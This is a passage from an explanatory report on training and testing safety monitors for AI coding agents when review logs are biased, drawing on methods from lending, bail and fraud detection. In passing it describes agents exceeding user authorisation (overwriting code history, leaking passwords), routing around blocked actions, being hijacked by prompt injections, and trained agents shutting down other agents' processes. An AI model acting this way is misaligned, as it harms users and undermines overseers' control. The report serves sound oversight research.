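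The strongest practical objection to adding friction is that users can avoid it. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switch to a mode with no sandbox or write rules that are far too broad, and that a sizeable minority inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off.

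Suppose a stricter review screen raises the catch rate in the running example from 50% to 65%, but users who would have reviewed a quarter of the harmful actions switch review off. Reviewers then see 90 of the 120 harmful actions and catch 58 or 59, slightly fewer than the 60 they caught before. The measured miss rate still falls, because planted cases reach only the users who kept review on. The log also loses the verdicts of the users who switched it off, who are unlikely to be a random sample.

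A company can avoid much of this by assigning the demanding procedures to people who can't easily opt out, such as specialist reviewers, and by using those procedures only for actions that could do serious damage. Where the agent's own user is the reviewer, the company should track both the miss rate and how many actions bypass review. It should count a stricter screen as an improvement only if the total harm caught goes up.

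## Training on a log that is already biased

A company that introduces random audits today still has its old log, in which reviewers saw only the actions escalated under a fixed threshold. If the log kept each action's full context, the best repair is a late audit, in which people review a random sample of the old unescalated actions now. Often this isn't possible, because the company deleted users' messages after a few weeks or stored only a few features of each action. Developers then have to make assumptions about the missing labels. Lenders, economists and medical researchers have developed several methods for this, each based on a different assumption.

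### Guessing the missing labels

Lenders use reject inference to guess whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. In the simplest version, the lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to score the refused ones, and labels each refused applicant good or bad according to a cutoff. The lender then trains a final model on both the real and guessed labels. This assumes that applicants with the same recorded features are equally risky whether or not the lender accepted them. Even when that is true, the guessed labels add no information beyond the first model's predictions, and that model's mistakes become training data for the final one.

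Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, developed a more cautious version:

1. Remove the refused applicants who least resemble accepted ones, because their outcomes are too hard to guess, and those who resemble them most, because they add little.
2. Have a simple model score a random sample of the rest and label only those with extreme scores. Label more of them bad than good, since refused applicants are probably riskier.
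3. Train a more powerful model on the real and guessed labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimated performance stops improving.

One model predicts the labels and a different one is trained on them, which makes the final model less likely to reinforce its own errors.

The researchers tested this on small loans in Spain from Monedo, which had accepted 39,579 applicants and refused 18,047. Monedo had also approved 1,967 at random, so the researchers could check their results on people the company would normally have refused. Of the accepted applicants, 39% defaulted, compared with 66% of those approved at random. The last column below gives the default rate if the lender accepted only the 20–40% of applicants who looked safest.

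| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Default rate among accepted |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Reweight the accepted applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Heckman model, two-step version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Cautious reject inference | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The cautious method did best, but in simulations it recovered only about a quarter of the performance lost to missing labels. Guessing labels for a small, carefully chosen group worked better than guessing them for everyone.

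Correcting the evaluation helped more. Kozodoi and colleagues used an existing model's scores to estimate each refused applicant's probability of default, then drew random labels from those probabilities. They measured the new model's performance on all applicants, accepted and refused, and averaged the results over many draws. The typical error in the estimated AUC was 0.011, compared with 0.123 when they tested only on accepted applicants. Using assumed loan sizes and interest rates, they estimated that better training could add up to 2.1 percentage points to the return on each dollar lent, and better evaluation up to 5.7.

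An oversight log is a harder case. Monedo lacked labels for about a third of its ordinary applicants, while the company in the running example lacks verdicts on 98% of actions. A model trained on the review queue would confidently label most of those actions safe, including many of the 70 that do unfamiliar harm. The filter in step 1 might remove some of the 70 because they look unlike anything reviewers saw. That would keep false labels out of the training data but would not teach the monitor to catch those harmful actions. The filter may be more useful for choosing which kinds of action to audit first.

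The corrected evaluation has a similar weakness. Suppose every verdict is right, so the company knows of 120 harmful actions in the queue. If it assumes that 0.01% of unescalated actions are harmful, it will estimate the monitor's recall at 92%. If it assumes 1%, the estimate falls to 11%. In lending, even poor guesses gave better results than ignoring refused applicants, but the estimate of a monitor's recall depends almost entirely on the guess.

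### Modelling why some cases have labels

A selection model is designed to correct for unrecorded information that influenced which cases got labels. The best-known one, by the economist James Heckman, has two equations. A case gets a label if *Xb* + *u* is above zero, and its outcome is *Xc* + *z*, where *X* is the recorded features, *b* and *c* are their weights, and *u* and *z* stand for everything unrecorded. The model assumes that *u* and *z* follow a joint normal distribution and estimates their correlation.

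Suppose a user interrupts an agent that is about to read an ordinary-looking file. Nothing in the log makes an interruption likely, so the user probably knew something the log doesn't record. If such surprising interruptions involve harm more often than the features predict, *u* and *z* are correlated. The model then lowers its risk estimate for similar actions that nobody interrupted.

The Heckman model doesn't help if a fixed threshold on logged information decided every escalation, because there is no hidden information to correct for. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, it beat cautious reject inference only when staff used hidden information to override more than 20% of the lending model's decisions. On Monedo's largely automated decisions, the two-step version did about as well as ignoring refused applicants. A version that estimates both equations together did much worse, with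 an AUC of 0.744.

The model's estimates also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) shows that outside knowledge can make such estimates more precise. It uses two constraints, one that fixes the overall rate of the outcome and one that assumes at least one feature affects who gets tested only through its effect on risk. A patient's height, for example, might affect her risk of cancer but shouldn't otherwise affect whether a doctor tests her.

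They applied this to 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, 51% of whom had a mammogram over the next ten years. Of those tested, 3% were diagnosed with breast cancer. They constrained the overall rate to 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among untested women. Without this constraint, their model estimated that risk rises with age and then falls, contrary to what doctors know. Mammograms are unusual for women under 50 in Britain, so the younger women who had them were unusually likely to have cancer. With the constraint, the estimated risk kept rising with age.

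Some of the women who had no mammogram in those ten years came back for a later visit, so the researchers could check them too. Among these women, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest.

A company could estimate its overall rate of harm from a random audit of a similar product. If that rate is 0.2%, then 200 of the 100,000 actions in the running example are harmful. The queue contains 120 of them, so the other 80 must be outside it. Using the overall rate stops a model trained on the queue from assigning a 6% risk to ordinary actions, but it doesn't show which actions those 80 are. Incident reports provide only a minimum for the total.

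The constraint on features is harder to meet. If users decide when to interrupt, the company needs a feature that affects interruptions only through danger. Time of day and an action's position in a long session don't qualify, because both also affect how closely users pay attention.

### Strict and lenient decision-makers

If cases reach strict and lenient decision-makers at random, some of the cases that one decision-maker leaves unlabelled will resemble cases that another labelled. The bail comparisons described earlier rely on this. Economists call the assignment an instrument if it meets three conditions: it affects which cases get a label, it is unrelated to the cases' hidden risk, and it affects the recorded outcome only through the decision.

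Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out what can be learned from an instrument, such as the random assignment of tasks to monitors. Suppose a company assigns tasks at random to two monitors. For a certain kind of action, one monitor escalates 90% of cases, and reviewers correctly find harm in 5% of the total. The remaining 10% could all be harmless or all be harmful, so the true rate of harm is between 5% and 15%. The other monitor escalates 30%, and reviewers correctly find harm in 3% of the total, so the true rate is between 3% and 73%. Since both monitors received the same mix of actions, the rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 5% and 15%. If the threshold for escalation is a 2% rate of harm, even the lower limit is high enough to justify escalating this kind of action.

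A formula can also give an exact figure by dividing the difference in harm found by the difference in escalation. Here it gives (5 − 3) / (90 − 30), or 3.3%, which can't be right because reviewers have already found harm in 5% of the actions. The formula needs a further assumption, which holds, for instance, if the recorded features contain everything useful for predicting harm. That assumption fails here because the monitors see more than the recorded kind of action and escalate the riskiest cases first, so the cases that only the first monitor escalates are safer than average.

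Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, hiding some labels according to the decisions of ten simulated loan officers. Training a model for the worst case within the possible range generally worked better than using the exact formula, even when the formula's assumption held. This is probably because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate. Inverse probability weighting did about as well as making no correction.

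Ranges are less useful when monitors escalate very few actions. If one monitor escalates 2% of a kind of action and another escalates 5%, the range's upper limit can't fall below 95%, because nobody has looked at the other 95%.

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) instead compares New York bail judges. It plots the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extends the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. Some real judges released 85% or more of defendants, so the trend does not have to extend far, but the estimate still depends on the trend's assumed shape. The paper's main aim was to remove racial disparities from risk scores, but correcting for the missing outcomes alone reduced the model's mean squared error by about 12.5%.

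A company can use differences in reviewers' strictness in the same way to find out what denied actions would have done. Lenient reviewers let more escalated actions run, and the outcomes show what similar actions might have done if stricter reviewers hadn't denied them. Rubber-stamping helps here, because a reviewer who approves everything is close to the imaginary judge. But the company has to record the outcomes of approved actions, which few companies do reliably. It must also assign cases to reviewers at random, so the method doesn't work when people review only their own agents. Differences between reviewers also provide no information about actions that the monitor never escalated.

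### Learning from agreement

If experts almost always make the same decision about a kind of case, a developer can treat that decision as the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for the child maltreatment hotline by adding the calls that workers almost never investigated to the training data as safe. This changed little on the real data, but on the altered data, where the ordinary model had generalised badly, it largely corrected the predictions for calls that workers confidently set aside.

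Organisations usually record only one expert's decision per case, so they can't directly observe whether experts agree. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) estimate agreement by measuring how much each expert's past decisions influence the model's prediction. If the prediction is confident and depends on many experts, they infer that the experts agree. If it depends on only one or two, they use the observed outcome instead of the experts' judgment. They warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief, and that the data alone can't rule this out.

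In an oversight log, an action gets a verdict only if the monitor escalates it, and a monitor with a fixed threshold always treats the same score the same way. Taking that consistency as a sign of expertise would mean labelling every unescalated action safe. Agreement among reviewers isn't much better evidence of safety, because reviewers who approve actions without looking also agree with each other.

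Agreement on denials is more convincing than agreement on approvals, because reviewers who approve by default have to depart from that default to deny an action. If several reviewers independently deny similar commands, they probably have a reason, although the commands may be unwanted rather than dangerous. A developer could therefore accept unanimous denials after a brief check, but accept unanimous approvals only if the same reviewers have caught that kind of harm in planted test cases.

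### Treating only denials as known

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning is designed for data in which some positive cases are labelled and the rest could be positive or negative. In an oversight log, confirmed denials are known harms, while approved and unescalated actions should be treated as unlabelled rather than safe. Developers should recheck the denials first, because these methods assume that every labelled positive is correct. In the running example, rechecking leaves 60 of the 79 denials.

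*A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* (Gong, Zulfiqar and colleagues, 2022) describes three approaches to learning from positive and unlabelled cases. The first picks out the unlabelled cases that differ most from the known positives and trains on them as reliable negatives, alongside the positives. This is a bad choice for a monitor, because unfamiliar harm looks very different from the harm reviewers have denied, and so would be treated as safe. The second weights the training cases, usually based on an estimate of how common positives are overall. The third treats every unlabelled case as negative but allows for some of those labels being wrong.

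The simplest correction assumes that every positive case has the same chance *c* of having a label. Then

P(confirmed denial | *x*) = *c* × P(harm | *x*)

so dividing the model's prediction by *c* gives the risk of harm. As with uniform noise, this changes the estimated level of risk but not the order, so the monitor would rank actions exactly as if the developer had labelled all the others safe.

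In the running example, 60 of the 200 harmful actions end in a denial, so *c* is 30%. But the chance of denial is 54% for familiar harm and 6% for unfamiliar harm. Dividing each group's denials by 30% gives an estimate of 180 familiar and 20 unfamiliar harmful actions, when there are 100 of each. The total is right, but the monitor would still give far too little weight to unfamiliar harm.

More advanced methods let the chance of a label vary from case to case. If a harmful action with certain features has a 6% chance of ending in a denial, each confirmed denial of that kind counts as about 17 harmful actions. That 6% is the monitor's escalation rate for that kind of harm multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate. Planted test cases can measure the catch rate, but estimating the escalation rate usually requires a random audit. If the monitor never escalates a kind of harm, the chance is zero,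 so there are no denials to count.

### Correcting for a measured miss rate

If a company has measured how often its reviewers miss harm, it can correct the verdicts on escalated actions by reversing the noise formula:

P(harm | *x*) = (P(denied | *x*) − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

Here *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the share of harmless actions that reviewers deny. In the running example, reviewers denied 1.4% of the unfamiliar-looking actions, which put these actions below the 2% threshold. With *m* at 80% and *f* at 1%, the formula gives a risk of 2.3%, close to the true 2.1%, and the next monitor would keep escalating them. If the developer used the average miss rate of 50% for everything, the estimate would be 0.9% and the monitor would stop escalating them. The company therefore needs a separate miss rate for each kind of harm.

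The result is also very sensitive to *f*. If the company measured *f* as 1.2% instead of 1%, the estimated risk would fall from 2.3% to 1.2%. Measuring *f* to within a standard error of 0.2 percentage points would take about 2,500 harmless test cases. Rechecking the 20 denials and discarding the 14 mistakes is much easier, and it makes *f* zero. The remaining 6 are 0.43% of the 1,400 actions, and dividing by the 20% catch rate gives 2.1%. However, the number of catches could easily vary by two or three by chance, which would change the estimate by a third or more.

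The developer can use the correction in training by giving approvals partial labels. Of the 1,380 unfamiliar-looking actions that reviewers approved, 24 were harmful, or 1.7%. So each of the 1,380 approvals can enter the training data twice, once as harmful with a weight of 0.017 and once as safe with a weight of 0.983. For familiar-looking approvals, the harmful weight would be about 0.067.

Planted test cases measure how today's reviewers perform, but the verdicts in an old log came from the reviewers and approval screens in use at the time. If reviewers have since improved, a correction based on those test cases will be too small. It also corrects only for rubber-stamping, because actions that were never escalated have no verdicts to correct.

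### Separate models for separate labels

Card companies also have to learn from two unequal kinds of label. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system in which a model scores authorised transactions and investigators check the most suspicious. The investigators phone the cardholders, so they usually learn whether a transaction was genuine, and they also label the card's other recent transactions. The remaining labels arrive later, when cardholders dispute charges. After a set period, the company counts any undisputed transaction as genuine.

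The investigators' labels are recent but few, and they cover only cards that already looked suspicious. The delayed labels cover all transactions but may be out of date, because fraudsters keep changing their methods. The company's data had roughly 160,000 to 185,000 transactions a day, while investigators could check about 100 cards. When developers pool all the labels, the delayed ones outweigh the investigators' findings because there are so many more of them.

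Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then averaged the two predicted probabilities. They tested this on more than 75 million transactions, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. In the main experiment, delayed labels arrived after seven days. The table gives the share of the 100 cards checked each day that had been used for fraud, and the AUC across all transactions.

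| Training labels | Fraudulent cards, 2013 | Fraudulent cards, 2014–15 | AUC, 2014–15 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Both kinds, separate models | 35% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Both kinds, pooled | 22% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 21% | 25% | 0.94 |
| Every label without delay (impossible in practice) | 25% | 30% | 0.96 |

The separate models found about 50% more fraudulent cards than the pooled model. They also outperformed a model that had every recent label immediately, because they gave more weight to cases like those investigators would see next. They still beat the pooled model when delayed labels took 15 days to arrive. Adjusting the balance between the two models each day did not noticeably improve on a simple average.

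The researchers also tried to correct the investigators' labels by weighting each case according to its chance of selection. This made the results worse, reducing the share of fraudulent cards from 32% to 25–26%. The cases most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be selected, so weighting reduced the influence of the most useful examples. The same method worked when the researchers instead chose the labelled cases at random from transactions above €500.

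A company with an oversight log can similarly train one model on verdicts and another on incident reports. The incident model should train only on actions old enough for most reports to have arrived, so the company first has to find out how long reports usually take. The verdict model shouldn't screen all traffic by itself, because in the fraud data, the model trained only on investigators' labels was good at choosing the top 100 cards but had the lowest AUC.

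Averaging may be the wrong way to combine the two models for agents. It prioritises actions that both models score as risky, which suits a company that wants investigators to focus on likely fraud. Suppose the verdict model estimates a command's risk at 0.1% because reviewers always approve it, while the incident model estimates 3% because similar commands have leaked passwords. The average is about 1.6%, so a monitor with a 2% threshold would let the command run. Escalating whenever either estimate exceeds the threshold would catch it but require more reviews.

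Both kinds of label are also weaker for agents than for cards. Fraud investigators ask the cardholder what happened, but reviewers of agent actions usually see only the request. Cardholders get a statement listing every payment and have money to lose, whereas few users get a similar list of what their agents did, so an unreported action is much weaker evidence of safety than an undisputed payment.

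### Relabelling the log with a stronger model

A current model can reread an old log and may judge it better than the original reviewers did. Suppose it catches 89% of the harmful actions in the running example and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Anthropic's classifier caught the same 89% share in the comparison with human testers. The model would flag about 72 of the 1,921 approved actions, 53 of them harmful, and people could check all 72 in under an hour.

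Among the 98,000 unescalated actions, it would flag about 1,050, of which only 71 would be harmful. A developer who trained on these flags without checking them would add about 980 false alarms to the training data. Checking the flags at 39 seconds each would take about 11 hours, less than half the time the stratified audit needed to find 12 harmful actions.

These figures depend on the new model being equally good at finding every kind of harm. Suppose it catches 89% of familiar harm but only 10% of unfamiliar harm, because it learned from similar data to the old monitor. It would then find about 16 of the 80 harmful actions. If a company assumed there were no others, it would estimate the old monitor's recall at 88% instead of 60%, and the next monitor would learn that the other 64 actions were safe. To detect this error, people have to review a random sample of the actions that the new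 model did not flag.

A stronger model used for relabelling can also share the old monitor's blind spots if it lacks the same information. If the log contains only `python3 setup.py`, neither model can tell what the script did. A developer should therefore give the relabelling model whatever the old monitor lacked, including what happened later in the session. For example, a user who writes "where did my branches go?" an hour after a deletion provides evidence that nobody had when the command ran. The new monitor won't have this evidence when it decides, so the developer should use it to choose the label but leave it out of the monitor's input.

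*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) uses a similar separation to train agents. Harm can be spread over many steps, none of which looks dangerous alone. The method condenses the history, leaving out instructions from later turns, so that the danger is easier to recognise. The model then proposes safe responses from this condensed version. The method pairs those that pass an audit with the original history, so the agent learns to act safely without the condensed version. A developer could label an old log in the same way, using a clear summary to judge each action and then training the monitor on the ordinary record.

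### Adding synthetic harmful cases

If a log contains few examples of a kind of harm, developers can create more. For *RePolicy* (2026), a language model wrote complete records of agents at work, both safe and unsafe, covering various combinations of tools and settings. The developers then removed near-duplicates and any records with impossible tool use or unsupported safety labels. *StepSafe* (2026) describes a monitor whose training data included attacks devised by several AI agents. The monitor achieved the best results of any open-source monitor on five agent-safety benchmarks, though that doesn't show how much the attacks contributed.

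Synthetic cases can teach a monitor about kinds of harm that the old monitor never escalated, which most of the other repairs can't do. But someone has to think of those harms first, and a generator that shares the old monitor's blind spots will produce many variations on familiar harm and leave the same gaps. As with planted test cases, past incidents and security testers can supply ideas, and so can a different model.

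Using the same generator to write both the safe and the unsafe cases, as *RePolicy* does, also prevents a simpler error. If all the harmful cases are synthetic and all the harmless ones are real, the monitor may learn to recognise the generator's style.

Removing bad examples from synthetic records may not remove everything the generator passes on. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that training agents on synthetic records that included hostile acts, such as shutting down another agent's process, made other misbehaviour more common. The increase persisted after the researchers removed every hostile act from the records. Records that were harmless from the start had a much smaller effect, which varied with the model that wrote them. These experiments trained agents rather than monitors, but they are a reason to use more than one generator and to test for unintended effects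 of training.

Synthetic data also contains a far higher share of harmful cases than real traffic. For example, *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) uses 432 malicious and 446 harmless scenarios to train and test a monitor for conversations. A balanced set gives the model enough harmful examples to learn from, but the model's predicted probabilities will be much too high for real traffic. If half of the training cases are harmful and the true rate is 0.2%, the developer has to divide the predicted odds by 499. A score of 90% then becomes a risk of 1.8%. This adjustment assumes that the synthetic cases otherwise resemble real ones, so the developer still needs some real labels to check it.

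### Data needed for each repair

| Repair | Data required | Main weakness in an oversight log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late random audit | Full context of old actions and time to review a sample | Auditors may miss harm |
| Reject inference | Features of every action and verdicts on similar ones | Labels unfamiliar harm as safe |
| Corrected evaluation | A credible risk estimate for each unescalated action | Estimated recall depends on that estimate |
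| Selection model | Escalations or interruptions that depended on unlogged information | No use if a fixed threshold on logged data made every decision |
| Comparing monitors | Similar tasks, randomly assigned to monitors with different thresholds | Little information about actions that score below every threshold |
| Comparing reviewers | Randomly assigned cases and the outcomes of approved actions | No information about unescalated actions |
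| Domain knowledge | A reliable overall rate of harm from another source | Doesn't identify which actions are harmful |
| Expert agreement | Decisions by several reviewers on similar actions, and evidence that they looked | Unread approvals also agree |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | Confirmed denials and the chance that each kind of harm ends in one | Fails for harm that was never escalated |
| Noise correction | Rechecked denials and a miss rate for each kind of harm | Corrects only escalated actions |
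| Separate models | Verdicts, and incident reports that have had time to arrive | Inconspicuous harm appears in neither |
| Relabelling | Full context, later events and people to check the results | The new model may share the old one's blind spots |
| Synthetic cases | Varied ideas for harm, matching safe cases and the real rate of harm | Omits harm that nobody has thought of |

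## Testing a new monitor before it replaces the old one

A developer might test a replacement monitor by holding back some of the old verdicts from training and checking how often the monitor's output matches them. In the running example, reviewers approved 96% of the queue, so a monitor that never flagged anything would match 96% of their verdicts.

### Why agreement with old verdicts is a poor test

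Testing a new monitor only on denied actions favors the old one. After rechecking the log, the company has 60 denied actions that it knows were harmful. Suppose the new monitor flags 57 of them, a score of 95%. The old monitor scores 100% because reviewers could only deny actions it had escalated. No replacement can beat that score, and one that catches harm the old monitor missed gets no credit for it. If the developers also count unescalated actions as safe, each of those catches counts as a false alarm.

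The table shows two invented monitors that both score 95% on this test.

| Harmful actions | Number | Monitor A flags | Monitor B flags |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Denied by reviewers | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| Approved by reviewers | 60 | 36 | 56 |
| Never escalated | 80 | 11 | 60 |
| All | 200 | 104 (52%) | 173 (86.5%) |

The old monitor's true recall was 60%, so replacing it with monitor A would lower recall, while monitor B would raise it considerably. The company can fill in only the first row of the table.

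### Bounds on recall

The company can still work out the lowest and highest recall that fit what it knows. Let *K* be the number of confirmed harmful actions, *k* the number of those that the new monitor flags, and *U* the number of harmful actions that nobody has confirmed. Recall is lowest if the monitor misses all of the unconfirmed ones and highest if it flags them all:

*k* / (*K* + *U*) ≤ recall ≤ (*k* + *U*) / (*K* + *U*)

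The gap between the two limits is *U* / (*K* + *U*), the share of all harm that nobody has confirmed. If the monitor flags 57 of 60 confirmed harmful cases and another 140 are unconfirmed, its recall is between 28.5% and 98.5%. A larger test set of the same kind wouldn't narrow that gap, since the company already has every confirmed denial.

What does help is confirming harm elsewhere in the log. The company could recheck all 1,921 approvals, which would take about 21 hours at the pace assumed for auditors, and then add the stratified audit from earlier, which finds about 12 harmful actions with middling scores, each representing five. Suppose monitor A flags 2 of the 12 and monitor B flags 11. Ignoring chance error, the limits narrow like this:

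| Evidence | Monitor A | Monitor B |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Confirmed denials | 28.5–98.5% | 28.5–98.5% |
| Plus rechecked approvals | 46.5–86.5% | 56.5–96.5% |
| Plus audit of middling scores | 51.5–61.5% | 84–94% |

After the recheck, the ranges still overlap. After the audit they don't, and the company can tell which monitor is better.

These limits assume the company knows there are 200 harmful actions in total, which it doesn't. If the audit finds no harmful actions among the low-score ones, up to 300 could remain there, and monitor B's lower limit falls to 168 out of 480, or 35%. Reviewing 9,000 low-score actions would take nearly 100 hours and find two harmful ones on average. With two finds, the 95% upper limit is about 63 harmful actions in that group, and monitor B's recall is at least 69%. Few companies will do this much review each time they update a monitor, so they shouldn't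 promise a recall that depends on unreviewed actions.

### Comparing the new monitor with the old one

A company deciding whether to switch monitors needs to know which one is better, and that is much easier to establish than either monitor's recall. The comparison depends only on the actions where the monitors disagree, because harmful actions that both flag or both miss don't affect it.

D'Amour points out that human decisions cannot be backtested, meaning nobody can check how a loan officer would have decided the same application without a computer's advice. But monitors are programs, so a company can run the old and new ones on every action and list where they disagree. The comparison is then uncertain only for actions that the new monitor alone would escalate, because the old log has no verdicts on them.

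Suppose monitor B would escalate 2,000 of the 100,000 actions, including 1,200 that the old monitor also escalated. Then 800 actions are flagged only by monitor B, 60 of them harmful, and 800 only by the old monitor, 7 of them harmful, so monitor B catches 53 more harmful actions. Carefully reviewing 200 random actions from each group would take a little over four hours and find about 15 harmful actions in the first group and one or two in the second. Scaling these results up to the full groups gives an estimated gain of 53, with a 95% interval from about 26 to 80. After 400 reviews, the company would know that monitor B is better, but it would still know nothing about the 20 harmful actions that neither monitor flags.

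The choice is harder if Monitor A escalates only 1,000 actions, because it then misses 16 more harmful actions than the old monitor but spares reviewers 984 needless checks. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) handle such trade-offs by assigning a loss of 1 to a missed case and a loss of ℓ to a false alarm, then comparing total losses. Monitor A is better only if ℓ is above 16/984, that is, if the company would accept one more missed harmful action to avoid about 61 needless reviews. The company should set ℓ before it sees the results, or its developers may be tempted to choose a value that favours the monitor they have built.

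Running both monitors on the same traffic doesn't show how a session would go under the new monitor alone. When the old monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for another route, and everything it does afterwards depends on that block. If the new monitor would have allowed the action or blocked an earlier one, its scores on the rest of the session are for a situation that would not have arisen.

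A randomised trial can compare the two monitors without knowing the total amount of harm. The company assigns each session to one monitor at random, so both get the same amount of harm on average, and any extra harm that one finds is harm the other would have missed. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a similar result for human decision-makers with and without AI advice. The difference between the two error rates can be calculated from the data, even though neither rate can. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 harmful actions from the old monitor's sessions and 85 from the new monitor's. Reviewers are then stopping about 40% more harm with the new monitor, whatever the true total. But a difference of 25 is barely large enough to rule out chance as a likely explanation, so the trial needs a lot of traffic. It also assumes that reviewers are equally careful with both queues, which the company can check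 with planted test cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used their method on 1,891 first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to require cash bail. In about half of the hearings, chosen at random, the judge received a recommendation based on a risk score. The recommendations did not make decisions significantly more accurate. Following them automatically would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge. In the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm did much better than judges. A monitor that has outperformed one company's reviewers therefore needs a new test before it replaces reviewers at another company.

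### Contraction

A company whose reviewers differ in strictness can also compare a new monitor with those reviewers. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, proposes a method for this called contraction. It uses outcomes rather than reviewers' verdicts, so wrong approvals don't distort the comparison.

Suppose the company assigns escalated actions to reviewers at random, 1,000 each, and 60 of each reviewer's actions are harmful. The most lenient reviewer denies 20, including 12 of the harmful ones. A stricter colleague denies 50 and catches 30, so harmful actions that she approved make up 3% of her cases. To find out whether the new monitor would choose 50 denials better than she did, the company goes through these steps:

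1. Take all 1,000 actions that the most lenient reviewer judged.
2. Set aside the 20 he denied, which never ran. The other 980 ran, so their outcomes can be known.
3. Rank those 980 by the new monitor's predicted risk.
4. Remove the riskiest until the approval rate matches the stricter reviewer's 95%. He has already denied 20, so this means removing 30 and leaving 950.
5. Count the harmful actions among the remaining 950 and divide by 1,000.

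Of the 980 actions, 48 did harm. If the company removes 30 actions and 24 of those are harmful, 24 harmful actions are left. That is a failure rate of 2.4%, compared with the stricter reviewer's 3%. Repeating steps 4 and 5 for other approval rates gives a curve of failures against approvals. The curve can't extend above an approval rate of 98%, because nobody knows what the lenient reviewer's 20 denied actions would have done.

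Because of those 20, the 2.4% reflects his denials as well as the monitor's. The monitor alone might have approved some of the actions he denied, so its own failure rate could be up to two percentage points higher or lower. This uncertainty shrinks as the reviewer denies fewer actions, so a reviewer who approves nearly everything provides the best data for this method, even if his verdicts are useless as training labels.

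Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on real data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. They report that it gave useful comparisons between people and models even when the people had seen information that was missing from the data. Other methods for missing labels usually fail then, but contraction works because it doesn't require guessing the outcomes of denied cases.

Contraction depends on how the company assigns cases to reviewers. Chen and colleagues call it a heuristic and say the bail comparisons rely on nearly random assignment and on judges who differ in leniency. If the lenient reviewer gets the routine requests, his approvals will look safe for reasons unrelated to the monitor.

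The other requirement is that somebody notices the harm. If people notice familiar harm but overlook unfamiliar harm, contraction will credit a monitor only for catching the familiar kind. The company could have someone investigate the outcomes of a random sample of approvals instead of waiting for complaints. Like any comparison between reviewers, contraction would still provide no information about actions that were never escalated.

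Contraction also ignores the other reviewers' outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues derived bounds that use them, as D'Amour explains. Suppose a company divides a queue at random between lenient and strict reviewers, and the new monitor would approve 95% of the actions in each group. In the lenient group, the monitor and the reviewers both approve 94% of all actions, made up of 91% that are harmless and 3% that are harmful. The outcomes of the other 1% that the monitor would approve are unknown, so its failure rate is between 3% and 4%. In the strict group, the actions that both approve are made up of 91.5% that are harmless and 2% that are harmful, again as shares of all actions. Since the two groups received the same mix, at least 91.5% of the queue must be harmless actions that the monitor approves, and at least 3% must be harmful ones that it approves. That leaves only 0.5% unknown, so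 the failure rate must be between 3% and 3.5%.

### Reading Anthropic's and OpenAI's results

Few companies publish tests of their monitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more than most, and their figures show how much the results depend on the choice of test cases. An agent's action is "overeager" if it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Prompt injections are instructions that someone plants in a file or web page to hijack an agent.

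| Result, spring 2026 | Test cases |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic: 17% missed | 52 real overeager actions |
| Anthropic: 5.7% missed | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
| Anthropic: 0.4% wrongly blocked | 10,000 real tool calls |
| OpenAI: 99.1% approved | Real requests that users had approved |
| OpenAI: 90.3% caught | Synthetic overeager actions |
| OpenAI: 99.3% caught | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds |

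Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the only figure in the table that measures missed harm on real actions. With only 52 cases, though, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only harm that people noticed. Anthropic used the same set to tune the first stage and choose the classifier's input, so the miss rate is probably lower than it would be on new cases. The result is enough to reject a claim that the classifier misses only 1% of overeager actions, but not to show whether a later version with a 12% miss rate is better.

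In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Ten such cases would be enough for a developer to act on, even without a precise miss rate. Anthropic says it has tried rewording the classifier's instructions but hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

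The 0.4% false-positive rate is much more precise, but it applies to each tool call, so a session with 26 calls has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. Anthropic reports that the classifier denies something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto and presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". If Gusto's sessions are at least that long and its error rate is similar, mistakes alone could account for the whole 10%. Someone would have to read a sample of the denials to find out.

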